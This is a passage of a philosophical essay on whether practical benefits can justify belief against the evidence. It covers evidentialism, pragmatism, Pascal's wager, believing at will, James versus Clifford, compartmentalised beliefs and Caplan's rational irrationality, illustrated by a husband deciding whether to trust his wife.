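A reason to believe something is also different from a reason to bring it about that one believes it. If a hypnotist could make Alexei trust Anna again, the 52 units would give him a good reason to book an appointment. It is less clear that they give him a reason to believe that she is faithful. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, points out that it can be rational to cause oneself to hold an irrational belief, just as it can be rational to cause oneself to act irrationally. (Parfit relied on a similar distinction when he answered Gauthier.)

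Alexei's belief is epistemically irrational, but philosophers disagree about why people should believe what the evidence supports, and about whether a large enough benefit can justify doing otherwise.

### Evidence as a means to the truth

On one view, epistemic rationality is a kind of instrumental rationality, because people want true beliefs and following the evidence is the best way to get them. Richard Foley defended a version of this view in 1987, and Hilary Kornblith defended another in 1993. Kornblith argued that anyone who has desires has a reason to care about the truth, even if they don't want it for its own sake, because true beliefs help them pursue whatever else they want more effectively.

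This view, epistemic instrumentalism, explains the authority of evidence without appealing to anything mysterious. It also fits the value of information theorem. But if Alexei followed the evidence, he would lose what he wants most. If evidence matters only because it serves people's goals, it is hard to see what is wrong with his belief.

In 2003 Thomas Kelly published the best-known objection to instrumentalism, which is that people can have evidence about things they have no wish to know. Suppose Max is looking forward to the last episode of a television series, and a colleague who has seen it shouts that Max's favourite character dies. Max had a good reason to avoid this information, but once he has heard it, he would be irrational to go on believing that the character survives.

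Kelly also gave examples of facts he didn't care about either way, such as whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. He could have evidence about Humphrey's family even if none of his goals depended on it. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a set of university course notes, discusses several replies. One is that people always want the truth a little, but sometimes want something else more. This may be true of Max, who wants to enjoy the episode, but Kelly has no competing desire in the Humphrey case.

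Another reply is that belief by its nature aims at truth, so anyone who has a belief shares that aim. Kelly thought this was a bad inference. The aim of a heart is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart has that aim.

Instrumentalists can also say that any fact might matter someday. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, gives the example of Delaware's official state drink, which could be the answer to a million-dollar question on a quiz show. Believing what the evidence supports usually does no harm, so even a tiny chance of a benefit makes it worthwhile. This is a good answer for Humphrey but not for Alexei, who has a great deal to lose by following the evidence.

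Hannon and Woodard object to the argument that, because the general habit of following evidence serves people's goals, they should follow it even when it doesn't help. They compare this to following a map that you have good reason to think is wrong here, just because it is usually right. The same problem arose for Gauthier's view that people should act on a disposition because it is useful overall.

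Willoughby therefore gives up the claim that everyone always has a reason to follow the evidence. He compares epistemic rationality to health. Good health helps people succeed at work, keep up a relationship or dance, so they have reason to look after it even if they never think about it, and that reason stays much the same when their other goals change. Accurate beliefs are useful in just as many ways, and people who regularly ignore evidence may find that they can't follow it when it matters. On this account, people nearly always have reason to believe what the evidence supports, but there may be exceptions. Alexei could be one of them. If he is, an instrumentalist can object only that beliefs like his usually do harm.

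Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, in *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons*, keep more of the ordinary view by distinguishing two roles of evidence. A belief is permissible only with adequate evidence, however little the subject matters. But evidence gives someone a positive reason to form a belief only if there is some reason to want the truth about the question. Nobody has to work out all the uninteresting consequences of what they know. So Kelly didn't need to form an opinion about Humphrey's family, but he would have been at fault for forming one by guessing.

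### Other people's need for the truth

Michelle Dyke, and later Hannon and Woodard, think instrumentalists have focused on the wrong people's goals. Nobody can find out everything she needs to know alone, so people depend on what others tell them. If everyone forms beliefs by the same sound rules, a listener can rely on a speaker's conclusion without rechecking the evidence. Wishful thinkers make this harder, because their errors spread to people who trust them.

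Communities therefore enforce the rules by trusting careless believers less, calling them irrational, and teaching children to ask for evidence. People come to see the rules as worth following in themselves, and Hannon and Woodard think this makes the rules work better. If people checked each time whether being honest about the evidence would benefit them, their testimony would not be very reliable.

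On this account, Alexei's gain doesn't excuse him, just as being in a hurry doesn't excuse a driver for running a red light. The rule exists for the sake of everyone who relies on it, and it would be useless if people could ignore it whenever following it hurt them. Max is bound by it too, although he would rather not know how the series ends.

Dyke argues that a community's goals give each member reasons to believe what the evidence supports. Critics have asked why a community's goals should give individuals such reasons. Stephen Grimm had earlier proposed that people have a duty to preserve things that might help others achieve their goals, including accurate information. The course notes include the objection that, under such a duty, nobody would be allowed to crumple a sheet of paper, since someone might have a use for a smooth one.

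Hannon and Woodard avoid this problem by denying that Alexei must have a reason to follow the rule. In their view, the rule applies to him in the sense that others can properly criticize him for breaking it. They accept the odd-sounding result that he ought to believe Anna is having an affair but may have no reason to. Philippa Foot had made a similar point about etiquette, whose rules apply even to people who don't care about them.

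That explains why other people disapprove of Alexei's belief, but it gives him little reason to change it. If he never talks about his marriage, nobody will be misled. Hannon and Woodard reply that almost everyone has some reason to follow the evidence, because bad habits of thought spread and most people want others to respect their judgement. This may give Alexei some reason to accept the evidence, but hardly one that outweighs his marriage.

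The social account also seems to make rationality depend too much on what is good for the group. Suppose the records show that a village's founder was a thief, but everyone in the village would be happier, and no one ever worse off, if they all believed he had been a hero. That belief would still go against the evidence. A defender of the account can say that the village needs a general rule of following the evidence and can't safely make exceptions. But if this exception were safe, the defender would be in the same position as the person following the wrong map.

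### Letting the benefits decide

Susanna Rinard (2017) argues in *No Exception for Belief* that people should hold a belief if it is useful enough, because the same standard applies to beliefs as to everything else. If it is rational to wear a raincoat when doing so has the highest expected value, it is also rational to believe something when believing it has the highest expected value.

Philosophers call this view pragmatism, and the examples that favour it are often more sympathetic than Alexei's. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, describes a patient with about a 20% chance of survival if she believes she will survive and about a 5% chance if she doesn't. Confidence improves her chances, as it does the climber's, but her belief, unlike his, will probably turn out to be false. Many people would still say that such an increase in her chance of survival is an excellent reason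 to hold it.

Rinard also cites philosophers who find such reasons in friendship and promises. Some argue that good friends think better of each other than the evidence warrants. Berislav Marušić argues that nobody can sincerely promise to stay married without believing they will, so a couple may have good reason to believe it even if they know how often similar couples divorce. Alexei could say he is only doing what a loyal husband should.

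Rinard's own version of pragmatism is stronger. It holds that evidence is a reason for belief only when believing what it supports is useful, which it nearly always is. If a reliable friend says he will pick you up from the airport in a white Toyota, you have reason to believe him because you need to find the car. If an ornithologist tells you there are black swans in Australia, curiosity is enough to give you a reason. But if you had no interest in a question, and your knowing the answer couldn't make anyone's life better, Rinard thinks that evidence about it would give you no reason to believe anything.

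A pragmatist doesn't have to approve of what Alexei does. Rinard counts moral considerations and benefits to others as practical reasons, so Alexei would have to consider Anna's interests as well as his own. He would also have to consider the belief's other effects. For example, a patient who is sure she will recover may neglect to make a will, and a husband who trusts his wife completely may put the house in her name.

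But to weigh these benefits and harms, Alexei needs to know how likely they are. He thinks there is a 40% chance that Anna will leave even if he trusts her. If he could choose this estimate for its benefits too, he might prefer the comforting belief that she will never leave, and he could then get whatever result he liked from his calculation. To avoid this, a pragmatist can say that the expected value of a belief depends on what the evidence shows about its consequences, not on what is pleasant to think about them. But evidence then has a role that doesn't come from usefulness, because it determines which beliefs count as useful.

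### Reasons of the wrong kind

Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief. In *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Shah (2006) observes that when people ask themselves whether to believe something, the question immediately becomes whether it is true. If Alexei asks himself whether to believe that Anna is faithful, he will find himself thinking about the hotel receipt. Shah adds that a reason for a belief must be able to lead a person to it directly, as a premise in their reasoning. The thought "my marriage depends on it" could lead Alexei to see a hypnotist, but he can't reason directly from that thought to the conclusion that Anna is faithful.

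Pamela Hieronymi gives a related explanation of why benefits are the wrong kind of reason for believing something. To believe that Anna is faithful is to settle the question of whether she is. The 52 units bear on a different question, whether it would be good for Alexei to believe this.

Kelly's argument depends on the difference between what causes a belief and what it is based on. Suppose a woman hears that Smith has won the lottery and drives to his house to ask for money. She finds him living in a mansion and realizes that he has been rich for years. She later learns that the lottery story was false, but she still believes he is rich. The story helped cause her belief, but the belief is based on what she saw at his house.

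We can apply the same test to Alexei. Suppose after a year of trusting Anna he falls in love with someone else and would welcome a divorce. His belief in Anna's faithfulness no longer does him any good, but it won't disappear for that reason. So the belief wasn't based on the value of his marriage, even though that value led him to it. Kelly concludes that this value can't make the belief rational.

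He finds the same pattern in fear and regret. Someone facing a wild animal that attacks when it smells fear would be much safer if she weren't afraid. But the animal is no less frightening, and fear is still appropriate. Someone who keeps wasting opportunities might do better in future if he felt more regret about the last one. To make him regret it, his girlfriend would have to show him what he had lost, not tell him how useful regret would be.

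Rinard objects that these arguments would rule out too many ordinary reasons. A hiker puts on wool socks because they are warm. An hour later her feet are too hot, so she no longer has this reason to wear them, but the socks stay on until she takes off her snowshoes. By Kelly's test, warmth was never her reason for wearing wool. Warmth also fails Shah's test, because thinking about warm feet can't put socks on her without some further action, such as opening a drawer.

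An evidentialist could answer that, strictly speaking, the hiker has reasons for her intentions and not for the state of wearing socks. Rinard replies with Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which the million-dollar prize couldn't lead Nora directly to the intention to drink. If a reason for an intention must be able to lead directly to it, the prize was no reason for Nora to intend to drink. Rinard concludes that the evidentialists' tests rule out practical reasons of any kind.

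Shah, however, accepts that the benefits of having an intention are not reasons for it. This concession seems less damaging than Rinard suggests. Warm feet are a benefit of wearing the socks, not of intending to wear them, and the thought of warm feet can lead the hiker directly to the intention. Nora had nothing to gain from drinking. On this view, her prize was the wrong kind of reason for an intention, just as Alexei's marriage is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. Belief is then not a strange exception, since people also can't form intentions, fears or regrets just because having them would be useful.

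A committed pragmatist can still say that Alexei's marriage is a reason for his belief even though it can only influence the belief indirectly. Rinard doubts that either side has an argument that should convince the other.

### One false belief for many true ones

Alexei's belief helps his marriage but not his understanding of the world. However, if epistemic rationality is a means to true beliefs, it should be rational to accept one false belief to gain enough true ones.

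In 2013 Selim Berker tested this with the case of an atheist who needs a research grant from a religious organization that funds only believers. She is a bad liar, so she can get the grant only if she really comes to believe in God. With the money she would make many important discoveries and correct many of her own mistakes, so a belief she now considers false would bring her many true ones. Yet hardly anyone would say that the grant makes it epistemically rational for her to believe in God.

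Hilary Greaves, who raised the problem about the leap, published an example in the same year in which the exchange is easier to measure. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out to play. If she is certain that there is no child there, all ten will come out. She knows all this, so she can predict what they will do once she has settled on a belief about the first child. Her average squared errors are:

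| | Certain there is a child in front of her | Certain there is not |
|---|---|---|
| Error about the child in front of her | 0 | 1 |
| Error about the other ten | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1 |

Emily will be more accurate overall if she denies what she can plainly see. With four children in the summerhouse, she would be equally accurate either way, and with more than four, denial is better. But it would still be absurd to call the denial epistemically rational. Greaves concluded that no theory that evaluates credences by their consequences for accuracy seems to match our judgements about cases like this.

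Berker's objection to these exchanges resembles a familiar objection to utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Critics say utilitarianism would justify sacrificing one person for larger benefits to others, and so ignores that they are separate people. Berker thinks a theory that justifies holding a false belief about God in order to gain true ones about physics similarly ignores that these are separate questions, each with its own evidence.

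Foley's version of instrumentalism avoids the problem in the grant case because its goal is to have true beliefs now, and the discoveries would come later. That doesn't help with Emily, who forms all eleven beliefs at once. An instrumentalist could say that the goal in forming each belief is just the truth about that one question. This gives the right answer in both cases, but it mostly gives up the idea that evidence matters as a means to an end. People who care about an end normally care about everything that promotes it, and on this view Emily would have to ignore ten true beliefs that she could easily have.

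In Kelly's examples, evidence gives Max and Humphrey reasons to believe something even where they have no goal. Emily has a goal, but it doesn't seem to give her an epistemic reason. Together, the three examples make a strong case that following the evidence is not just a way of pursuing one's own ends, even if the end is truth.

### Irrational but innocent

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti thinks some irrational beliefs deserve credit for the good they do to people's thinking. She calls such a belief epistemically innocent if it meets two conditions, which *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) quotes from her 2020 book. First, the belief must bring the person a significant epistemic benefit, such as helping her gain or keep knowledge or understanding. Second, a less irrational belief that would bring the same benefit must not be available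 to her.

For example, a delusion may relieve anxiety so severe that the person can hardly think, or give them enough confidence to stay interested in the world. Bortolotti counts this as an epistemic benefit because it preserves the person's ability to learn. She also interprets the second condition broadly. A better belief may be unavailable because the person can't reach it, because giving up the old one would be too painful, or because the better explanation makes no sense to them.

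Saving Alexei's marriage isn't an epistemic benefit, so it doesn't make his belief innocent. But if acknowledging the affair would make him too depressed to work or concentrate, the belief might meet both conditions. Emily's denial of the child in front of her meets them easily, because she couldn't hold a more rational belief about that child and still be right about the other ten. Bortolotti can accept this without absurdity because she doesn't claim that innocent beliefs are rational.

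But her broad reading of the second condition may excuse too much. The more painful the truth would be, the more easily a belief counts as innocent, but pain also tempts people to ignore evidence. A belief can also be innocent even if it does more harm than good, and Bortolotti accepts that many delusions do.

Peters applies the two conditions to the belief that AI chatbots are conscious. He says most experts think there is little or no evidence for it. He argues that the belief can be innocent in a first-time user who can't imagine how else a machine could talk like a person, or in someone isolated or bereaved who relies on feeling understood. He doesn't consider it innocent in people who just find chatbots more convenient than friends, or in developers who know better and profit from the idea. Peters adds that people aren't automatically blameworthy for a belief that fails the conditions.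 A user who gets no epistemic benefit from the belief might still have an excuse, for instance if the chatbot's design misled her and she had no access to better information.

### Is there one overall "ought"?

Alexei has strong epistemic reasons to believe that Anna is having an affair and strong practical reasons to believe, or make himself believe, that she isn't. He can't satisfy both, so he may want to know what he should believe all things considered.

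Steglich-Petersen and Skipper point out that evidentialists face this question as well as pragmatists. In their example, an experienced fisherman has good evidence that the herring will come early this year, and a billionaire offers him a million dollars to believe that they will come late. An evidentialist will say that the money is only a reason to bring the belief about. But if the fisherman does so, he will hold a belief that goes against his evidence, so he still has to choose which reasons to follow.

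Some philosophers doubt that practical and epistemic reasons for belief can be weighed against each other. Berker, who describes the two as "like oil and water", notes that they behave differently when evenly balanced. If you have equally good practical reasons to spend some money or save it, you may do either, but if you have equally good evidence for and against a claim, you should suspend judgement. Andrew Reisner adds that evidence can be conclusive, so that nothing could strengthen it, whereas a practical reason could always be stronger, since the billionaire can always offer more.

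Steglich-Petersen and Skipper think epistemic and practical reasons can be compared if epistemic reasons are instrumental. The strength of an epistemic reason then depends on how much reason someone has to want the truth and on how likely the belief is to be true. Suppose, for example, that being right about Anna is worth *V* to Alexei, apart from its effects on his marriage. Believing in the affair is worth 0.9*V*, and believing that she is faithful is worth 0.1*V* + 52. The two are equal when *V* is 65. Alexei should accept the evidence if the truth matters more to him than that, perhaps because he couldn't bear to live in a pretence, but not if it matters less.

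This gives Alexei one answer, but only if epistemic reasons are instrumental, and the cases of Max and Emily count against that. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper acknowledge that their solution won't help people who reject instrumentalism.

Rinard also thinks there is a single answer, and that practical reasons alone determine it. Rinard's *Equal Treatment for Belief* criticizes views on which what someone should believe can differ from what she should get herself to believe. It does sound strange to advise Alexei to make himself believe something he should not believe. But it was easy to understand Parfit's similar advice to take the drug when facing the robber, even though you will act irrationally once it works.

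Richard Feldman denies that there is any overall "ought" for belief. On his view, Alexei ought epistemically to believe that Anna is having an affair, and he may have practical reasons to believe otherwise, but no further fact settles what he just plain ought to believe. Alexei still has to decide whether to see the hypnotist, but that is a choice between acts, so evidentialists can let practical reasons settle it, just as pragmatists do. If the benefits are large enough, Rinard would say that Alexei ought to believe that Anna is faithful. Kelly could agree that he ought to make the appointment, but would still call the resulting belief irrational.

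## Pascal's advice: trying to give oneself a useful belief

If Alexei decides he would be better off trusting Anna, he still has to find a way to do it. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal considered the same difficulty around 1660 in *Pensées*, his unfinished notes on why people should believe in God. He argues that reason can't settle whether God exists, and that nobody can avoid betting one way or the other. Someone who bets on God stakes only something finite, such as worldly pleasures, and may win eternal happiness.

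The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* puts the argument in terms of expected utility. If a person's credence that God exists is *p*, betting on God is worth

*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × (something finite) = ∞,

however small *p* is, as long as it isn't zero. Betting against God has a finite value, so she should bet on God.

The French philosopher Denis Diderot objected that an imam could use the same reasoning for Islam. The calculation also supports many actions besides betting on God outright. Someone who bets on God only if a coin lands heads halves her chance of an infinite reward, but half of infinity is still infinity. Even going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value if there is some chance that the person will end up believing in God. Some defenders reply that, among options with infinite value, people should choose the one most likely to bring the reward.

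Pascal's practical advice could apply to any useful belief, since it doesn't depend on the reward being infinite. He imagines a reader who accepts the argument but is by nature unable to believe. Pascal tells him to stop looking for proofs and to copy people who once had the same trouble. They began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal says this will make the reader believe and will "deaden" his "acuteness" (*vous abêtira* in French, literally "will make you a beast"). The reader says this is what he fears, and Pascal asks what he has to lose.

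### Why belief cannot simply be chosen

Most philosophers agree that people can't believe something just by deciding to. In *Problems of the Self*, Williams thinks nobody could believe at will, because believing something means taking it to be true. He contrasts this with blushing at will, which people can't do because of how human bodies happen to work, but which someone with a different body might be able to do.

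Suppose Alexei could decide at noon to believe that Anna is faithful. He would know that he could have decided this whether or not she was. At one o'clock he would have to consider her faithfulness a fact while remembering that he had adopted the belief without regard to the facts. Williams argues that he couldn't do both in full awareness. He could keep the belief only if he didn't suspect that he had chosen it. But if that were true of every belief he chose, he could never know that he could choose beliefs.

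Harvard's course notes *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) raise a problem with this last step. People know that they can forget things, even though they cannot identify any particular fact that they have now forgotten. Alexei might likewise know that he could choose beliefs without being able to identify any that he had chosen. A defender of Williams can answer that forgetting happens to people, whereas choosing is something they do, and people normally know what they are doing.

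According to the notes, someone might be able to choose a belief only when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Pascal's reader is in that position, but Alexei has strong evidence of an affair.

### Habit, company and attention

Williams accepts that people can give themselves beliefs indirectly, for example with drugs or hypnosis. He imagines a father whose son has almost certainly drowned at sea. If the father wants his son to be alive, hypnosis can't help. But he may want to believe that his son is alive, because he is unbearably miserable without that belief. Seeing a hypnotist would then serve his purpose, though Williams calls the plan deeply irrational.

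One danger is that the father may never be able to stop getting rid of beliefs. After the hypnosis he might find a letter from the coastguard, or wonder why his son never rings. He would have to remove every belief that pointed towards his son's death, and Williams suggests that this could end in paranoia.

Pascal's method is slower and relies on habit and the company one keeps. In *The Will to Believe*, James thought that company shapes most people's convictions. He told his audience that they believed in molecules and democracy mainly because those opinions had prestige, not because they understood the grounds for them. Selective attention can also change beliefs, as it did for the debaters who prepared one side of a motion. A person could use it deliberately by choosing what to read.

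Pascal would deny that he was teaching people to deceive themselves. He thought that passions kept the reader from faith, and that religious habits would weaken those passions. But similar habits in another religion might have led the reader to a different faith, so the strength of the reader's conviction is little evidence that it is true.

### When the evidence cannot decide

James thought the wager would persuade only people who were already inclined to believe. He joked that if he were God, he would take particular pleasure in denying the reward to anyone who believed because of such a calculation. But he agreed with Pascal that people may sometimes choose a belief because they hope it is true.

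For James, this is legitimate only if the evidence can't settle the question and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both options seem like real possibilities to the person. It is forced if the person can't avoid choosing. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one isn't forced, because one can stay at home. A choice is momentous if the stakes are high and the opportunity may never come again, as with an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. Most scientific questions don't qualify, since most people can wait for more evidence.

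James also argued that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, and that people have to decide how much each matters. Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false one is worth −*c*, and having no opinion is worth 0. A belief with probability *p* of being true then has an expected value of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Someone who minds error as much as she values truth should believe whatever is more likely than not. If she minds error nine times as much, she should believe only what she is more than 90% sure of.

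James's point is that she can't work out from the evidence what *c* should be. He compares people who would rather believe nothing than risk a mistake to a general who keeps his soldiers out of battle forever so that none gets hurt.

However, people can often act without making up their minds. James describes a man who won't propose to a woman until he is sure she will be an angel to live with. By waiting, he loses her just as he would by marrying someone else, but he could have proposed while still unsure.

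In James's better examples, a belief helps to make itself true, as the climber's confidence does. A man who assumes that people like him is friendlier to them, and so they come to like him. Faith could not bring God into existence, but James suggests that people might never find evidence of God unless they are willing to believe first. This is hard to test, because someone who has worked to acquire a faith is likely to interpret later experiences in light of it.

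### The shipowner

James was answering the English mathematician William Clifford, who thought that nobody should ever believe anything on insufficient evidence. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford describes a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He suspects it needs an expensive overhaul. But he reminds himself that it has survived many storms, puts his trust in Providence, and comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

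Clifford holds the shipowner responsible for the deaths because he had no right to believe the ship was safe. In Clifford's view, the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. One might reply that the owner went wrong only in what he did, since he could have felt certain and still had the ship inspected. Clifford answers that a man who is already convinced can't investigate as fairly as one who is in doubt.

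James's rule doesn't excuse the shipowner, because an inspection could have settled the question. But the rule relies on people to judge honestly whether evidence could settle a question, and a shipowner who wants to avoid an expensive overhaul may easily persuade himself that nobody can know how long a ship will last.

Clifford condemned even harmless wishful thinking because he thought it made people credulous. He compared it to a theft the victim never notices, which still makes the thief dishonest. A person who doesn't care whether his beliefs are true also encourages others to tell him whatever he likes to hear. Clifford's argument is a good reason to be wary of Pascal's method, which works partly by dulling judgement. But he gives no evidence that every comforting belief has these effects, and it seems harsh to tell the father of the drowned man that his private hope threatens society.

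### Beliefs behind a wall

Perhaps people can limit the damage by keeping a useful false belief away from the rest of their thinking. Nate Soares recommended this in *Dark Arts of Rationality*, a 2014 essay on LessWrong. He thought it fairly likely that he could eventually understand any idea another person had had. When a technical problem overwhelmed him, he treated this as certain, because certainty kept him going. He also thought that willpower runs out, but while studying he told himself that his didn't. This stopped him from using tiredness as an excuse, though he still rested when he was worn out.

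Soares regularly checked these "local" beliefs against his real ones and wrote that he never fully believed them. They may therefore have been closer to pep talks than to false beliefs, in which case they do not count against Williams's argument.

The useful belief also has to stay separate from the accurate beliefs a person needs for other decisions. A student who tells herself while studying that she never gets tired needs to remember that she does when deciding whether to drive home at two in the morning. In *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, Anna Salamon points out that minds can't update every belief after each new piece of evidence, so some beliefs get cut off from one another by accident. A person who deliberately keeps beliefs apart may find it even harder to notice when evidence about one should change another.

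Soares used a riskier technique to motivate his work on AI safety. He let his intuitions accept that dangerous AI would almost certainly arrive within twenty years, although his considered view was much less certain. He didn't recommend this to others, because it could cause guilt and intense stress. A note now at the top of the essay disclaims all of it and says people can get all the benefits it describes without false beliefs.

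### Too late to be fooled

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in 2007 that nobody can rationally choose their own errors. In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, he considers a driver who overrates his own skill, so he feels relaxed on the road and doesn't wear a seat belt. To know whether feeling relaxed is worth the added danger, the driver would have to find out how well he really drives and how likely he is to crash. But once he knew, he couldn't go back to his mistaken belief. If he stays overconfident without finding out, he is taking a risk without knowing how large it is.

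One reply is that he could decide by looking at how confidence affects other drivers. Suppose it makes 95 out of every 100 drivers like him better off by 1 unit each, and the other 5 worse off by 10 each because they crash. The average gain is 0.45, so he has reason to want the confidence without knowing which group he belongs to. But if each crash makes the driver worse off by 40, the average is a loss of 1.05. He still needs accurate information about the risks, and he may find it hard to feel confident after studying crash statistics.

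Someone else can also do the filtering. A novelist could ask her agent to send her only the good reviews, and then she would have nothing to forget. If she reasoned perfectly, she would allow for the reviews she hadn't seen and wouldn't overrate her book. But people often fail to make such allowances, so she might well overrate it. Either way, she wouldn't have to read cruel remarks.

The writer Julia Galef makes a different objection, that a pleasant error removes the motive to fix what is wrong. If the novelist thinks her dialogue is excellent, she won't work on it, and her next book will have the same fault. This is a serious drawback when people can fix the problem. It matters less to the father, who can do nothing to save his son.

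### Mistakes that other people pay for

In the economist Bryan Caplan's theory, people don't have to choose their errors knowingly. The abstract of his 1999 paper, quoted in Reason magazine's *Rational Irrationality*, treats irrationality as a good like any other, which people "buy" more of when it costs them less. The Wikipedia article *Rational Irrationality* explains that people become less careful when mistakes do them little harm, but that this isn't doublethink, because they don't decide to believe what they know is false. Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* quotes Descartes, who expected to find more truth in people's reasoning about their own affairs, where they would suffer badly for their errors, than in a scholar's speculations.

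Caplan's main example is politics. The Independent Institute describes his explanation for why voters support protectionism (shielding domestic producers from foreign competition). A single vote has almost no effect on policy, so voters can choose whichever view makes them feel good about themselves.

Suppose a country has ten million people, all of whom vote, and a tariff would cost each of them £100. One woman gets £1 worth of enjoyment from supporting it because doing so makes her feel patriotic. If her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, it costs her a thousandth of a penny on average, but it costs the country as a whole £100, because the tariff would cost £1 billion in total. If enough people vote as she does, the tariff passes, and each of them loses £100 in exchange for £1 worth of enjoyment.

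In *The Logic of Collective Belief*, Caplan calls rationality in politics a collective good that individuals have little incentive to supply. He adds that elections favour politicians who sincerely share voters' mistaken beliefs.

The woman's belief serves her ends only if she cares very little about other people. If she would give up more than a penny to save a stranger from losing a pound, the expected harm to the country outweighs her £1 of satisfaction. The shipowner was in a similar position, because insurance limited his own losses and most of the harm from his mistake fell on his passengers.

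Critics doubt that voters are responding to how little their errors harm them, since people who vote often seem to think their votes might count. Another difficulty is that the woman can't approve of the bargain while she holds the belief, because she thinks the tariff will help the country and so doesn't think her view harms anyone. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024) notes that Caplan's voters believe in the policies they support and are not just expressing their values.

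Caplan can reply that people may check their beliefs less carefully when errors do them little harm, without working out how great that harm is. But this makes the word "rational" somewhat misleading. Incentives affect how carefully the woman checks her beliefs, yet she hasn't weighed anything up and decided that the error is worthwhile.

### The benefit without the falsehood

People can often get the benefit of a false belief without holding it. Soares's student can remind herself that feeling tired after ten minutes is usually a false alarm, and work for another twenty before deciding whether to stop, without believing that her willpower never runs out. Soares also describes a musician who wants to be a rock star but plays better when she cares about music for its own sake. He suggested that she change her goals, but a commenter replied that she could instead stop thinking about fame while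 she practises.

Clifford, though strict about belief, accepted that people must often act on probabilities before they have enough evidence to believe. Pascal's reader could therefore go to mass to see what it is like, without trying to deaden his judgement. Pascal also promised that the reader would become honest, grateful and a sincere friend, but a person can work on these qualities without believing in God. If God gives the eternal reward only to believers, however, the reader cannot gain it without believing.

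Sometimes people can make the belief true. In Richard Feldman's example, someone who wants to believe that the lights are on can switch them on. Alexei could talk to Anna and try to repair the marriage. If she ended the affair, he could believe that she was faithful without ignoring any evidence.

Correcting a false belief can do harm if nothing replaces it. *The Dangers of a Little Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some false beliefs limit the damage from people's other mistakes. Overconfidence did this for the student with present bias.

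A comment on *A Dialogue on Doublethink* describes people who may have no good substitute for a useful belief. They have to profess certain beliefs in public or face serious reprisals, and they feel terrible when they lie. A woman in this position might be better off if she came to believe what she had to say. She would no longer need the belief if she could move somewhere safer, but if she can't, Pascal's advice may be her best option.
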